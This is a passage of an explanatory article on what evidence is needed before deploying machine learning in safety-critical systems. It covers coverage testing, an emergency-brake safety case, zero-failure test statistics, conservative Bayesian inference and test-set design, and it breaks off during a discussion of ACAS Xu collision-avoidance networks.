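# Evaluating machine learning for safety-critical and secure applications: what evidence is needed before deployment

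## What is evaluated, and why ordinary software tests are not enough

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems. Engineers have worked out over decades how to check such systems before anyone depends on them. Many of these systems now contain machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Several of the established checks work poorly on such software, so manufacturers, regulators and buyers need other evidence to decide whether a system is fit to use.

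The uses vary widely. In aviation, Collins Aerospace has built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, as described by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. In cars, networks detect pedestrians in camera images so that the car can brake for them. In medicine, they mark signs of disease in scans. In network defence, they classify incoming files as harmless or malicious. This last use is security-critical because an opponent gains from the network's mistakes and tries to cause them. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) generated malicious files that trained detectors classed as harmless. Many applications are both safety-critical and security-critical. For example, a vandal can use stickers to fool a car's vision system.

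No system is free of risk. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. That level differs between an airliner and the same aircraft in military service. Someone has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place.

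### From training data to a working system

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations that use millions or even billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers collect examples and label each with the answer they take as correct, called the ground truth. For a pedestrian detector, this means drawing a box around every person in every image. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss function, which measures the network's errors on those examples. The loss rarely reaches zero, and the National Academies point out that even a loss of zero would not guarantee correct results on new images.

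Generalisation is how well a model performs on new data from its intended domain. Robustness is how well it maintains that performance when natural causes or an attacker disturb its inputs. Both can look good in the laboratory and then suffer from distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used and the data the model later receives. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital that treats mostly military veterans.

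For most critical uses, engineers freeze the model's parameters after training. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes these "learned" systems from "learning" ones, which keep adapting in operation, and calls for different methods for each. If a model keeps changing after it is tested, the test results describe an earlier version. Even a frozen model's outputs can change slightly when it is moved from the powerful computers that trained it to a small one on board. Engineers therefore evaluate the machine learning component, which is the trained model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

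A component can cause harm only when something acts on its output, so a hazard is a behaviour or state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car braking without cause. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, work through a hypothetical network that uses three cameras to estimate how far an aircraft has strayed from the runway's centre line after touchdown. The autopilot steers on those estimates. They consider one version in which a human can override the autopilot and one in which no human can. An error has different consequences in the two versions, even though the network and its accuracy are the same. They conclude that studying the model in isolation is insufficient, and that a safety argument has to connect its accuracy, robustness and data to hazards of the aircraft. Other parts of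 the system may also prevent harm, for example when a second sensor catches the network's error.

### How engineers assure conventional software

Engineers conventionally start by listing what could go wrong and judging how bad and how likely each outcome is. They then give each function an assurance level, which sets how much rigour it needs. In civil aviation, developers of level A software, whose failure could cause a catastrophe, must meet 71 objectives under the current guidance. Developers of level D software, whose failure would have minor effects, must meet 26. The cruising-altitude adviser is at level D because a pilot decides whether to follow it. Paul and colleagues assume level A for the runway system.

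Engineers then write requirements for what the software must do and break them down until each is detailed enough to program. They trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to find any code that no requirement calls for.

Tests written from requirements can leave parts of the code not run. Structural coverage measures the share of the code that the tests have run. The simplest form counts statements, and a stricter form also counts both outcomes of every decision. Level A software needs modified condition/decision coverage, where tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay fixed.

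A car might have a rule to brake if an object is on a collision course, impact is less than four seconds away, and the object is a pedestrian. These three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* explains a method that needs only *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions joined by "and", which is four here. In one test, all three conditions are true and the car must brake. In each of the other tests, only one condition is false and the car must not brake. If it does, the code has ignored that condition.

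The measure is useful because it finds gaps in tests that looked complete. In one of Hayhurst and Veerhusen's examples, three tests seem enough for the requirement "A or B, but not both". The programmer has written it as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and the analysis shows that no test covers the case where A and B are both false. Engineers disagree about whether the measure is worth the money. In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry, 74% of respondents called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. But the measure has a clear meaning, and testers can use a shortfall to find what to test next.

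### Why each step weakens for a trained network

Engineers use machine learning to detect pedestrians because nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what makes an image contain one. The National Academies observe that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs, and it contains mistakes wherever an annotator forgot to draw a box around an object. It can also specify things nobody intended, as when a classifier for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

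Engineers can still require a network to be right a certain share of the time, but this is a weaker requirement because it doesn't specify which cases may go wrong. If a network is 93% accurate, the 7% of cases it gets wrong could all be children.

Tracing requirements to the code that implements them is even harder with a neural network. A reviewer can point to the line of code that compares the time to impact with four seconds, but not to the parameters that let a network recognise a person in a dark coat, because individual parameters have no human-readable meaning. For the same reason, the reviewer cannot find parameters that serve no requirement. In a research plan, the FAA calls low-level tracing and repeatable testing "not appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies".

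Structural coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because a test suite of one image can score as high as a suite of a million. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, with hardly any branches. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the neurons (the network's small computing units) to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage. Pei and colleagues had already found that a single randomly chosen input ran all of the code for most of the networks they tested.

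Pei and colleagues proposed a replacement, neuron coverage, which counts a neuron as covered only when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. By that measure, the single input covered less than 10% of the neurons. Their tool searched for inputs that both raised neuron coverage and made similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of errors in 15 models. One steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

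The tool clearly finds faults, but there is only poor evidence that high neuron coverage means a model has been tested enough. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that about 25 random inputs can bring neuron coverage close to 100%, and that faulty behaviour can still be found after that. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and the experiments that followed the original idea. One of those experiments found no significant correlation between this type of coverage and the error rate on natural inputs. High-coverage tests had exposed many errors largely because they were generated with attack-like methods. Measures that compare a test input with the training data did better in some studies, while other correlations appeared or disappeared depending on the dataset and the size of the test set. *Revisiting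 "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) disputes the experiments used to show that a newer criterion measures the quality of a test suite, but accepts those on its use for generating inputs.

A better formula may not fix this. A programmer who writes a branch intends the program to treat every input that reaches it the same way, so a passing test on one input is some evidence about the rest. This reasoning doesn't apply to neurons, because two nearly identical images can activate mostly the same neurons and still lead to opposite outputs.

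The older methods still apply in full to the radar software and the brake controller around the network, and to the code that runs the network's arithmetic. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether aviation's existing standards suit machine learning and, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, concluded that traditional methods are insufficient on their own.

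### The running example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency brake for country roads, built in a driving simulator, and gives its complete safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian at that spot. A separate check rejects images that do not resemble the training data. This check is a runtime monitor, which watches a component in operation and triggers a safe response when it finds a problem. If the monitor accepts the detection, the car brakes at full power.

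The top requirement is that the system brakes "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Each half of that phrase has its own hazard:

- **A missed pedestrian.** Borg and colleagues rate the severity as very high, with a high risk of death. Controllability is also high, because the driver can still brake.
- **Braking without cause**, or "ghost braking". The severity is high and can be fatal. Controllability is very low, because the driver has no chance to counteract the brakes.

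Reducing one hazard increases the other. If engineers let the detector report a pedestrian on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer people, but the car will brake for more traffic cones.

The detector's requirements include a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres and false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. These are per-image rates rather than hazard rates. The camera supplies at least ten images a second, so a pedestrian missed in one image may still be detected in the next. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would miss a pedestrian in five consecutive images about 1.7 times in a million (0.07⁵). But misses are correlated, since low sun that hides someone in one image usually hides them in the next. Borg and colleagues therefore also require that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian in no more than one image.

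### The claim that evidence must support

"The detector is safe" is too vague to test. A claim that evidence can support or undermine has this form:

> In this domain, this hazard occurs less often than this rate, with this confidence, and against this attacker.

The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as country roads in daylight below a certain speed. The operational profile describes how often each situation in that domain occurs in real use. A detector that fails only at dusk, for example, will have a different accident rate in Sweden than in Spain. The acceptance criterion is the highest rate of the harmful event that people will tolerate, and they must set it before testing so that nobody can fit it to the results. Because any test is finite, it can support a claim about that rate only with limited confidence. A threat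 model states what an attacker knows, can change and wants.

One claim for the emergency brake, with invented numbers, might be that ghost braking occurs less than once in a million kilometres on dry country roads in daylight, with 95% confidence. The claim would have to hold even if someone without access to the car's software put printed patterns beside the road. A second claim has to cover missed pedestrians, because a system that never brakes would satisfy the first. Real criteria can be far stricter. The National Academies cite failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems, compared with the 5% error that counts as excellent on a well-known image benchmark.

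A failure that is rare in ordinary driving can become frequent under attack, because an attacker who has found it can repeat it at will. Borg and colleagues left attackers out of their safety case because the automotive standard they followed, ISO 21448, excludes them, so the case supports only a claim about accidents.

Any such claim requires two checks. Verification asks whether the system meets its requirements, and validation asks whether those requirements suit the intended use. To verify the emergency brake's detector, engineers measure whether it finds pedestrians once the time to collision drops below four seconds. To validate the requirement, they ask whether four seconds is enough, which Borg and colleagues checked by calculating braking distances at different speeds. The two are easy to confuse in machine learning because the examples serve as the specification. If nobody collected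 images of wheelchair users, a detector can pass every test on data from the same collection and still miss wheelchair users on the road. Machine learning engineers also call the data they use to tune a model "validation data", which has little to do with validation in this sense.

Each kind of evidence is more relevant to some parts of the claim than to others. In the table, a scenario is a described sequence of events used as a test case, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van.

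| Kind of evidence | Part of the claim it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Statistics of failure-free testing | The rate and the confidence |
| Test sets and benchmarks | The component's share of the hazard, on data from the domain |
| Simulation and scenario tests | The hazard in rare or dangerous parts of the domain |
| Mathematical proof | Every input within a precisely bounded set, including some attacks |
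| Tests against deliberate attack | The attacker |
| Tests on final hardware and of runtime monitors | The hazard in the deployed version, and departures from the domain |
| Trials with users and staged release | The hazard when people are part of the system |
| Safety records in use | The rate under the real operational profile |

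## How much failure-free testing supports a low failure rate

The most direct way to measure how often a system fails is to run it in real conditions and count the failures, which car makers call field testing. Rare failures often don't occur during a test, so a count of zero doesn't mean the rate is zero. A car that has driven 1,000 km without an accident might still average one every 10,000 km. A short calculation gives the distance it must drive without an accident to support a claim that its accident rate is low.

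### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that harmful events happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of *R* per kilometre. The number of events in a distance *d* then follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* events is

> P(*k*) = e^(−*Rd*) × (*Rd*)^*k* / *k*!

For *k* = 0, this is e^(−*Rd*). Testers want to avoid passing a system whose rate is worse than the acceptance criterion *A*. Among such systems, one that is only just too bad has the best chance of getting through a test of length *τ* without an event, and that chance is e^(−*Aτ*). If the testers accept a probability *α* of passing it by luck, they set e^(−*Aτ*) equal to *α* and solve for the distance:

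> *τ* = −ln(*α*) / *A*

The automotive standard ISO 21448 contains this formula, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) derives it for an emergency brake. At 95% confidence, *α* is 0.05 and −ln(*α*) is almost exactly 3, so the test must cover three times the distance in which one event is tolerable.

If the harmful event is ghost braking that injures someone, and the criterion is one per 10 million km (an invented figure), the car has to drive about 30 million km without such an event. Testers can also plan a test that allows one event. They add the probabilities of zero and one event and solve e^(−*Aτ*)(1 + *Aτ*) = 0.05, which gives about 47 million km.

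| Confidence | No event allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 million km | 17 million km | 27 million km |
| 95% | 30 million km | 47 million km | 63 million km |
| 99% | 46 million km | 66 million km | 84 million km |

ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. The automotive industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, according to Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016).

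The longer tests are attractive because the shortest one rejects many good systems. A brake that is twice as safe as the criterion requires has only a 22% chance of driving 30 million km without a harmful event. One that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance of passing that test and a 92% chance of passing the 47-million-km test, which allows one event. But testers have to choose the test beforehand. If they plan for 30 million km, see one event and continue to 47 million, a brake right at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

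The 95% describes the test, which a brake at the limit would fail 95 times in 100. This is different from a 95% probability that this particular brake is acceptable. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people make decisions on either. The second kind also requires some view, formed before the test, of how good the brake is likely to be.

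### Counting brakings instead of injuries

Most ghost brakings harm nobody, because the road behind is empty or the following driver reacts in time. Testers can therefore count every ghost braking and work out how many are tolerable. ISO 21448 proposes estimating the share that cause harm by multiplying three probabilities: that someone is exposed to danger when the car brakes, that nobody can control the situation, and that the outcome is severe enough to count as harm. If another car is close behind in 25% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 40% of those, and half of the collisions injure someone, then one ghost braking in 20 causes harm.

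The limit becomes one ghost braking per 500,000 km, and the required test shrinks from 30 million km to about 1.5 million km without a ghost braking. This reduction depends on the estimate that one ghost braking in 20 causes harm. If one in five does, the test has to cover 6 million km. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the calculation includes no confidence level for the three probabilities, and that it is wrong if these depend on each other in ways the engineers overlooked.

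### Road deaths and aircraft failures

Kalra and Paddock applied the same rule to fully autonomous cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

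That is the minimum, and it assumes that the cars kill no one during the test. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Road testing can show much sooner whether a car injures people too often, because injuries are more common. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

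The requirement for critical aircraft systems is harder still to demonstrate. Showing a rate of one failure per billion flight hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying without pause would need about 342 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many such systems.

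### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-low rates

Two papers from 1993 examined whether using test results more cleverly could avoid the need for so much testing, and both concluded that it could not. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli first considered running many copies at once. They required a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

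They then considered reliability growth models, which use the lengthening intervals between failures to predict how reliable a program becomes as programmers remove its faults. In one program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 after six fixes. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because the common faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in data from a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time to failure less than fourfold.

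Their main argument is simpler. Suppose an observer knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their model of complete ignorance, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), so it has an even chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first see the program run that long without failing. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially have believed in the million before testing began.

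Enough testing is feasible for some systems because they act rarely and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a month and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would meet their requirement. Testing at that speed would save no time for a flight controller or a pedestrian detector, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

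About 20 years after their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that its message still held. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but doubt had moved to whether the test equipment was realistic and whether the program that judged the outputs was right. They also said that the lowest failure probability anyone can show depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They therefore rejected the common reading of their earlier paper that nobody can ever show a probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Their argument concerns cases where testing is the only evidence, and Strigini defended the RAND result on that condition in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

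### What has to stay the same

The zero-failure rule holds only if events are independent, the rate is constant and the test resembles real use. A pedestrian detector's failures cluster in conditions such as low sun, so the test's routes, seasons and times of day have to match the operational profile. Driving 30 million km on motorways in summer would satisfy the formula but provide almost no evidence about country roads at dusk.

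The software also has to stay the same, because tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested (*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, 2021). If engineers retrain the detector after 20 million km without an event, the count strictly goes back to zero, even if the new version was meant to be better. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse that fault makes the program. Retraining is a particularly awkward fix because it can change any of the network's parameters, which engineers can't interpret.

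Under this rule, developers must therefore choose after a failure between leaving a known fault in place and fixing it but losing their test kilometres. In practice, they limit this loss by recording the raw sensor data and replaying it through each new software version. Betschinske and colleagues accept replay in place of a new field test for every software change, provided that engineers have validated the replay method. Replay doesn't work if a camera is changed or moved, because the old recordings don't show what the camera would see in the new setup.

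### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reviewed ten approaches to reducing the required test distance, with funding from the car-parts supplier Continental. They rated each approach on whether engineers can calculate its effect, what threatens its validity, what it still lacks before it can be used, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They stress that the ratings are their own judgement. They found no approach that was both widely accepted and fully worked out, and none that could completely replace field testing.

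**Splitting the hazard into steps** uses the fact that a rare failure often begins with a more common one. Every ghost braking begins with a false collision alarm from the radar, so the rate of ghost braking is the rate of false alarms times the probability that the network confirms one. Engineers can estimate these two factors separately, and if each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the product has at least 95%.

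If the radar raises a false alarm every 500 km, the network may confirm at most one false alarm in 1,000 to stay below one ghost braking per 500,000 km. Showing this by the zero-failure rule takes about 3,700 false alarms, none of which the network confirms. Collecting them on the road takes 1.85 million km, more than the 1.5 million km of the direct test. The method saves driving only if the false alarms come from somewhere else, such as recordings from earlier cars. Engineers then have to show that the old alarms resemble the new ones, which Betschinske and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

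Redundancy could support a much lower failure rate. If two separate channels must both fail to cause harm, each can have a far higher failure rate than the whole system, and a short test can confirm that rate. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million executions and they fail independently, two fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, this gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability could be as high as about 10⁻².

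Nobody can confirm the independence by testing, since failures that coincide once in ten million hours would probably not appear in a century of testing. Experiments on less reliable programs give reason to doubt it. Butler and Finelli cite one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Programmers working separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A radar and a camera work on different physical principles, so they probably share fewer weaknesses than two programs written from the same specification, but heavy rain can affect both.

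In **sequential testing**, testers compare how likely the record so far would be for a good system and for a bad one after each event or stretch of driving, and stop once the ratio is high or low enough to decide. One failure no longer forces them to start again, but the minimum test distance is hardly shorter. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, the usual version has a shorter minimum distance than the zero-failure rule only if testers accept at least a 92% chance of rejecting a system that is good enough. They also criticise a published application to driver assistance that needed less driving because it no longer guaranteed that systems worse than the criterion would be rejected.

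**Extreme value analysis** is one of the approaches they consider most worth researching. Engineers measure how close the system came to failing, such as how near it was to braking without cause, then fit a statistical distribution to the closest calls and extrapolate to actual failures. In studies of ordinary driving, this method used much less driving to predict collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, but the result depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness.

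Another approach is to demand less confidence, but Betschinske and colleagues say this could look like negligence without a good justification. Testers can also choose difficult routes and correct for the choice by importance sampling, or move part of the work to simulators and test tracks. The last approach is to use what engineers already know about the system.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

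Bayesian statistics starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is before the test. The test results make the rates that fit them more plausible and the others less so. The updated distribution directly gives the probability that the failure rate is acceptable.

The difficulty is choosing the prior. One that treats all rates as equally plausible again gives 30 million km for the emergency brake. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians also widely accept as uninformative, gives only about 19 million km because it puts more weight on rates near zero. The difference of about 11 million km comes from the choice of prior, not from any evidence about the brake.

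Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to use prior knowledge without claiming more than people have. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed an early form of it, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, adapted it to autonomous vehicles, for which an assessment has to allow for some failures. For the emergency brake, it works like this:

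1. The assessor states only what the evidence supports. For example, she is 90% confident that the brake causes at most one harmful event per 100 million km, ten times better than the criterion.
2. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, since it says nothing about how the 90% is spread below that rate or the 10% above it.
3. She looks for the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. For a test without events, this prior puts the whole 90% at exactly one event per 100 million km, because a clean test is least likely there among the good rates. It puts the 10% at the acceptance criterion, or an imperceptible amount above it, because a clean test is most likely there among the unacceptable rates.
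4. She applies Bayes' rule to these two points. After *d* million km without an event, her confidence that the brake meets the criterion is

> 0.9 e^(−*d*/100) / (0.9 e^(−*d*/100) + 0.1 e^(−*d*/10))

With this prior, confidence reaches 95% after about 8.3 million km. Every other prior that fits her statement would give at least as much confidence, so her choice of prior does not inflate the result.

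The saving of almost 22 million km comes entirely from starting with 90%. If she starts with 50%, she needs 33 million km, slightly more than the zero-failure rule requires. A developer's track record might justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose previous systems all met their targets. With no prior knowledge of the developer's success rate, the probability that the next system also succeeds after *n* successes and no failures is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Eight successes would justify 90%, if the ninth system resembles the others and someone has established that all eight met their targets. Both conditions are hard to meet for a new type of neural network. Betschinske and colleagues advise against informative priors until there is an agreed method for deriving them. This is a sensible default, although it ignores relevant evidence when a manufacturer has long records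 from a very similar system.

More testing doesn't always help an assessor who doubts that failures are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that if her initial confidence is too low, favourable results will eventually reduce it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found the same pattern and attributes it to persistent conditions. A very long run without failures may mean that the system is good, or that a long period of easy conditions has hidden how bad it is.

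### What a failure log has to record

Salako and Muhammad's main result is about the records used in such a calculation. They consider a monitor in an autonomous car that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should, just as the emergency brake can brake for nothing or miss a pedestrian. Many logs record that a failure happened but not which kind. An assessor might expect conservative Bayesian inference to allow for the missing detail, since it always assumes the worst prior.

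Whether the log records the type of failure makes no difference until the monitor fails. In one example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails in at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions, and she rules out a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ for either type of failure. The monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ decisions without a failure, which gives her 95% confidence in a certain upper limit on its failure probability. Then it fails once, and her confidence drops. Restoring the 95% takes about 10¹⁰ further decisions without failure if the log doesn't record the type of failure, and about 10¹³ if it does. At ten decisions a second, one car would need 32 years in the first case and 32,000 years in the second.

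The more detailed log leads to a more pessimistic answer because a sceptic can use it to describe a good monitor that fits the record very badly. Suppose the failure was a needless intervention. The sceptic can imagine a monitor that meets its target and almost never intervenes needlessly, but whose other type of failure is common enough to make the long clean run unlikely too. If good monitors are like this, the record is strong evidence of a bad one. If the log gives only total failures, the sceptic has to choose between making the failure surprising and making the clean run surprising, because a very low total failure rate does the first and a higher rate does the second.

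In a more extreme version, the assessor sets a minimum only for the two types combined. A good monitor might then never produce the type of failure that occurred, so a single failure reduces her confidence to zero and no amount of further testing restores it. When logs don't record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible split of the failures between the two types and using the lowest.

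Their targets are illustrative, and they don't convert decisions into kilometres or injuries. They also assume that someone has classified every decision correctly, which is difficult when the monitor intervenes. If a car brakes and there is no collision, engineers have to work out from the recorded data whether it would have hit someone if it hadn't braked.

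## Test sets and benchmarks

Engineers can test a detector by running it on recordings for which people have already established the ground truth, and counting the errors. They then don't have to work out after the event whether a car should have braked. A collection of such recordings is a test set, and a benchmark is a test set that many developers share, with an agreed way of scoring. At ten images a second, a detector processes 100,000 images in less than three hours, so engineers can repeat the test on every new version. But the score measures only the detector, not the whole car, and it predicts performance on the road only if the images resemble what the car will meet there.

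### Sampling from the operational design domain

For the emergency brake, engineers would list whatever affects how a pedestrian looks to the camera, such as light, weather, distance and clothing, then give each factor a range and estimate how often each value occurs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a process for aircraft. It follows the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which wants a more detailed description for the machine learning component than for the system around it. Engineers need that detail to check whether their data are complete and representative.

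Complete data contain every condition in the domain, and representative data contain the conditions in the proportions of real use. A dataset of limited size can rarely be both. If one pedestrian in 1,000 appears in fog at dawn or dusk, a representative sample of 3,000 pedestrians would include about three in such fog, too few to estimate a miss rate reliably. Engineers can collect 300 more examples of pedestrians in this fog, calculate a miss rate for each condition and weight the results by the operational profile. If the detector misses 40% of pedestrians in this fog and 2% elsewhere, the weighted miss rate is 2.04%. Because the fog hardly changes the average, engineers have to report the miss rate in fog separately.

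Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out MLEAP, a two-year project managed by EASA, to find out how developers could meet EASA's requirements. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. None of the methods the consortium tried could isolate these factors, and all of them needed an expert to interpret the results. Measuring completeness objectively would require knowing everything that can occur in the domain, which nobody knows for domains such as public roads.

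In medicine, the relevant conditions include patient groups and types of equipment. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends reporting results separately for such subgroups. It suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites may be appropriate.

### What 3,000 images can show

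The zero-failure rule applies to images as well as kilometres. If a detector misses no pedestrians in 3,000 images, each showing a different pedestrian sampled at random from the domain, its miss rate is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A detector with a 0.1% miss rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05) of getting through all 3,000 images without a miss.

Three thousand neighbouring video frames provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent images, because results on neighbouring frames are correlated. At ten frames a second, they cover five minutes of driving. If the camera sees one pedestrian at a time, each for five seconds, the frames show only 60 people. If the detector finds each person either in all 50 frames or in none, the test amounts to 60 trials. Finding all 60 people would then show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 4.9%.

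Most cases lie somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent images as

> *n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of frames, *m* is the number of frames per pedestrian and *ρ* is the correlation between results on two frames of the same pedestrian. With 50 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth about 118 independent images, and the limit is 2.5%. A test without misses gives no way to estimate *ρ*, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count pedestrians instead of frames. Even 60 may be too generous if the camera car filmed everyone on one street on the same afternoon.

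### Separating test data from training data

If engineers shuffle video frames and split them at random, nearly identical images end up in both the training set and the test set. This is data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during development. The test score then partly measures what the model has memorised. Engineers can prevent this by putting all the data from each drive, location or patient in the same set.

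The FDA recommends testing on data from clinical sites that supplied no development data. This is a stricter check because a model can pass a test by relying on an irrelevant clue that appears in both the development and test data. For example, if a hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, a network might learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease, and test data from the same hospital would not expose the mistake. The FDA also allows developers to remove incorrect or incomplete records from training data, but says they should process test data only as the finished device will process its inputs.

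Leakage can also happen through the developers. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of finding all 3,000 pedestrians. If developers try 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers who study the images the detector failed on can raise that chance further by adjusting the detector to those images, without improving it on any others. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they keep the test data away from the people developing the model. Independent testers can hold the data and release only the result.

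### Errors in the labels

Suppose annotators overlook 2% of the pedestrians in a test set, and the detector misses exactly the same people. Its measured miss rate is zero, although its true miss rate is 2%. Adding more images labelled the same way would not reveal the problem. Some overlap is likely, since a person in dark clothes under trees is hard for both annotators and the detector to spot. If the detector instead finds someone the annotators overlooked, the test counts a correct detection as a false positive.

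In medicine, the ground truth may be a matter of opinion. The FDA calls the best available account of a patient's true condition the "reference standard" and asks manufacturers to describe its uncertainty. If clinicians supply it, manufacturers should report how many took part, their qualifications and how much their judgements varied. The FDA also recommends that annotators work without seeing each other's decisions. Their disagreements then show how often individuals make mistakes, but don't reveal errors that all of them share.

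### Why average accuracy is the wrong score

The MLEAP Consortium examined neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. The original system looks up its advice in large tables, and the networks are meant to reproduce these tables using less memory. The system can give five instructions: do nothing, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right. Most entries in the tables are "do nothing", so a network that never advised a turn would be accurate most of the time but prevent no collisions. Accuracy can also penalise safe advice. When another aircraft approaches head-on, turning either way may avoid it, but only the turn in the table is scored as correct.

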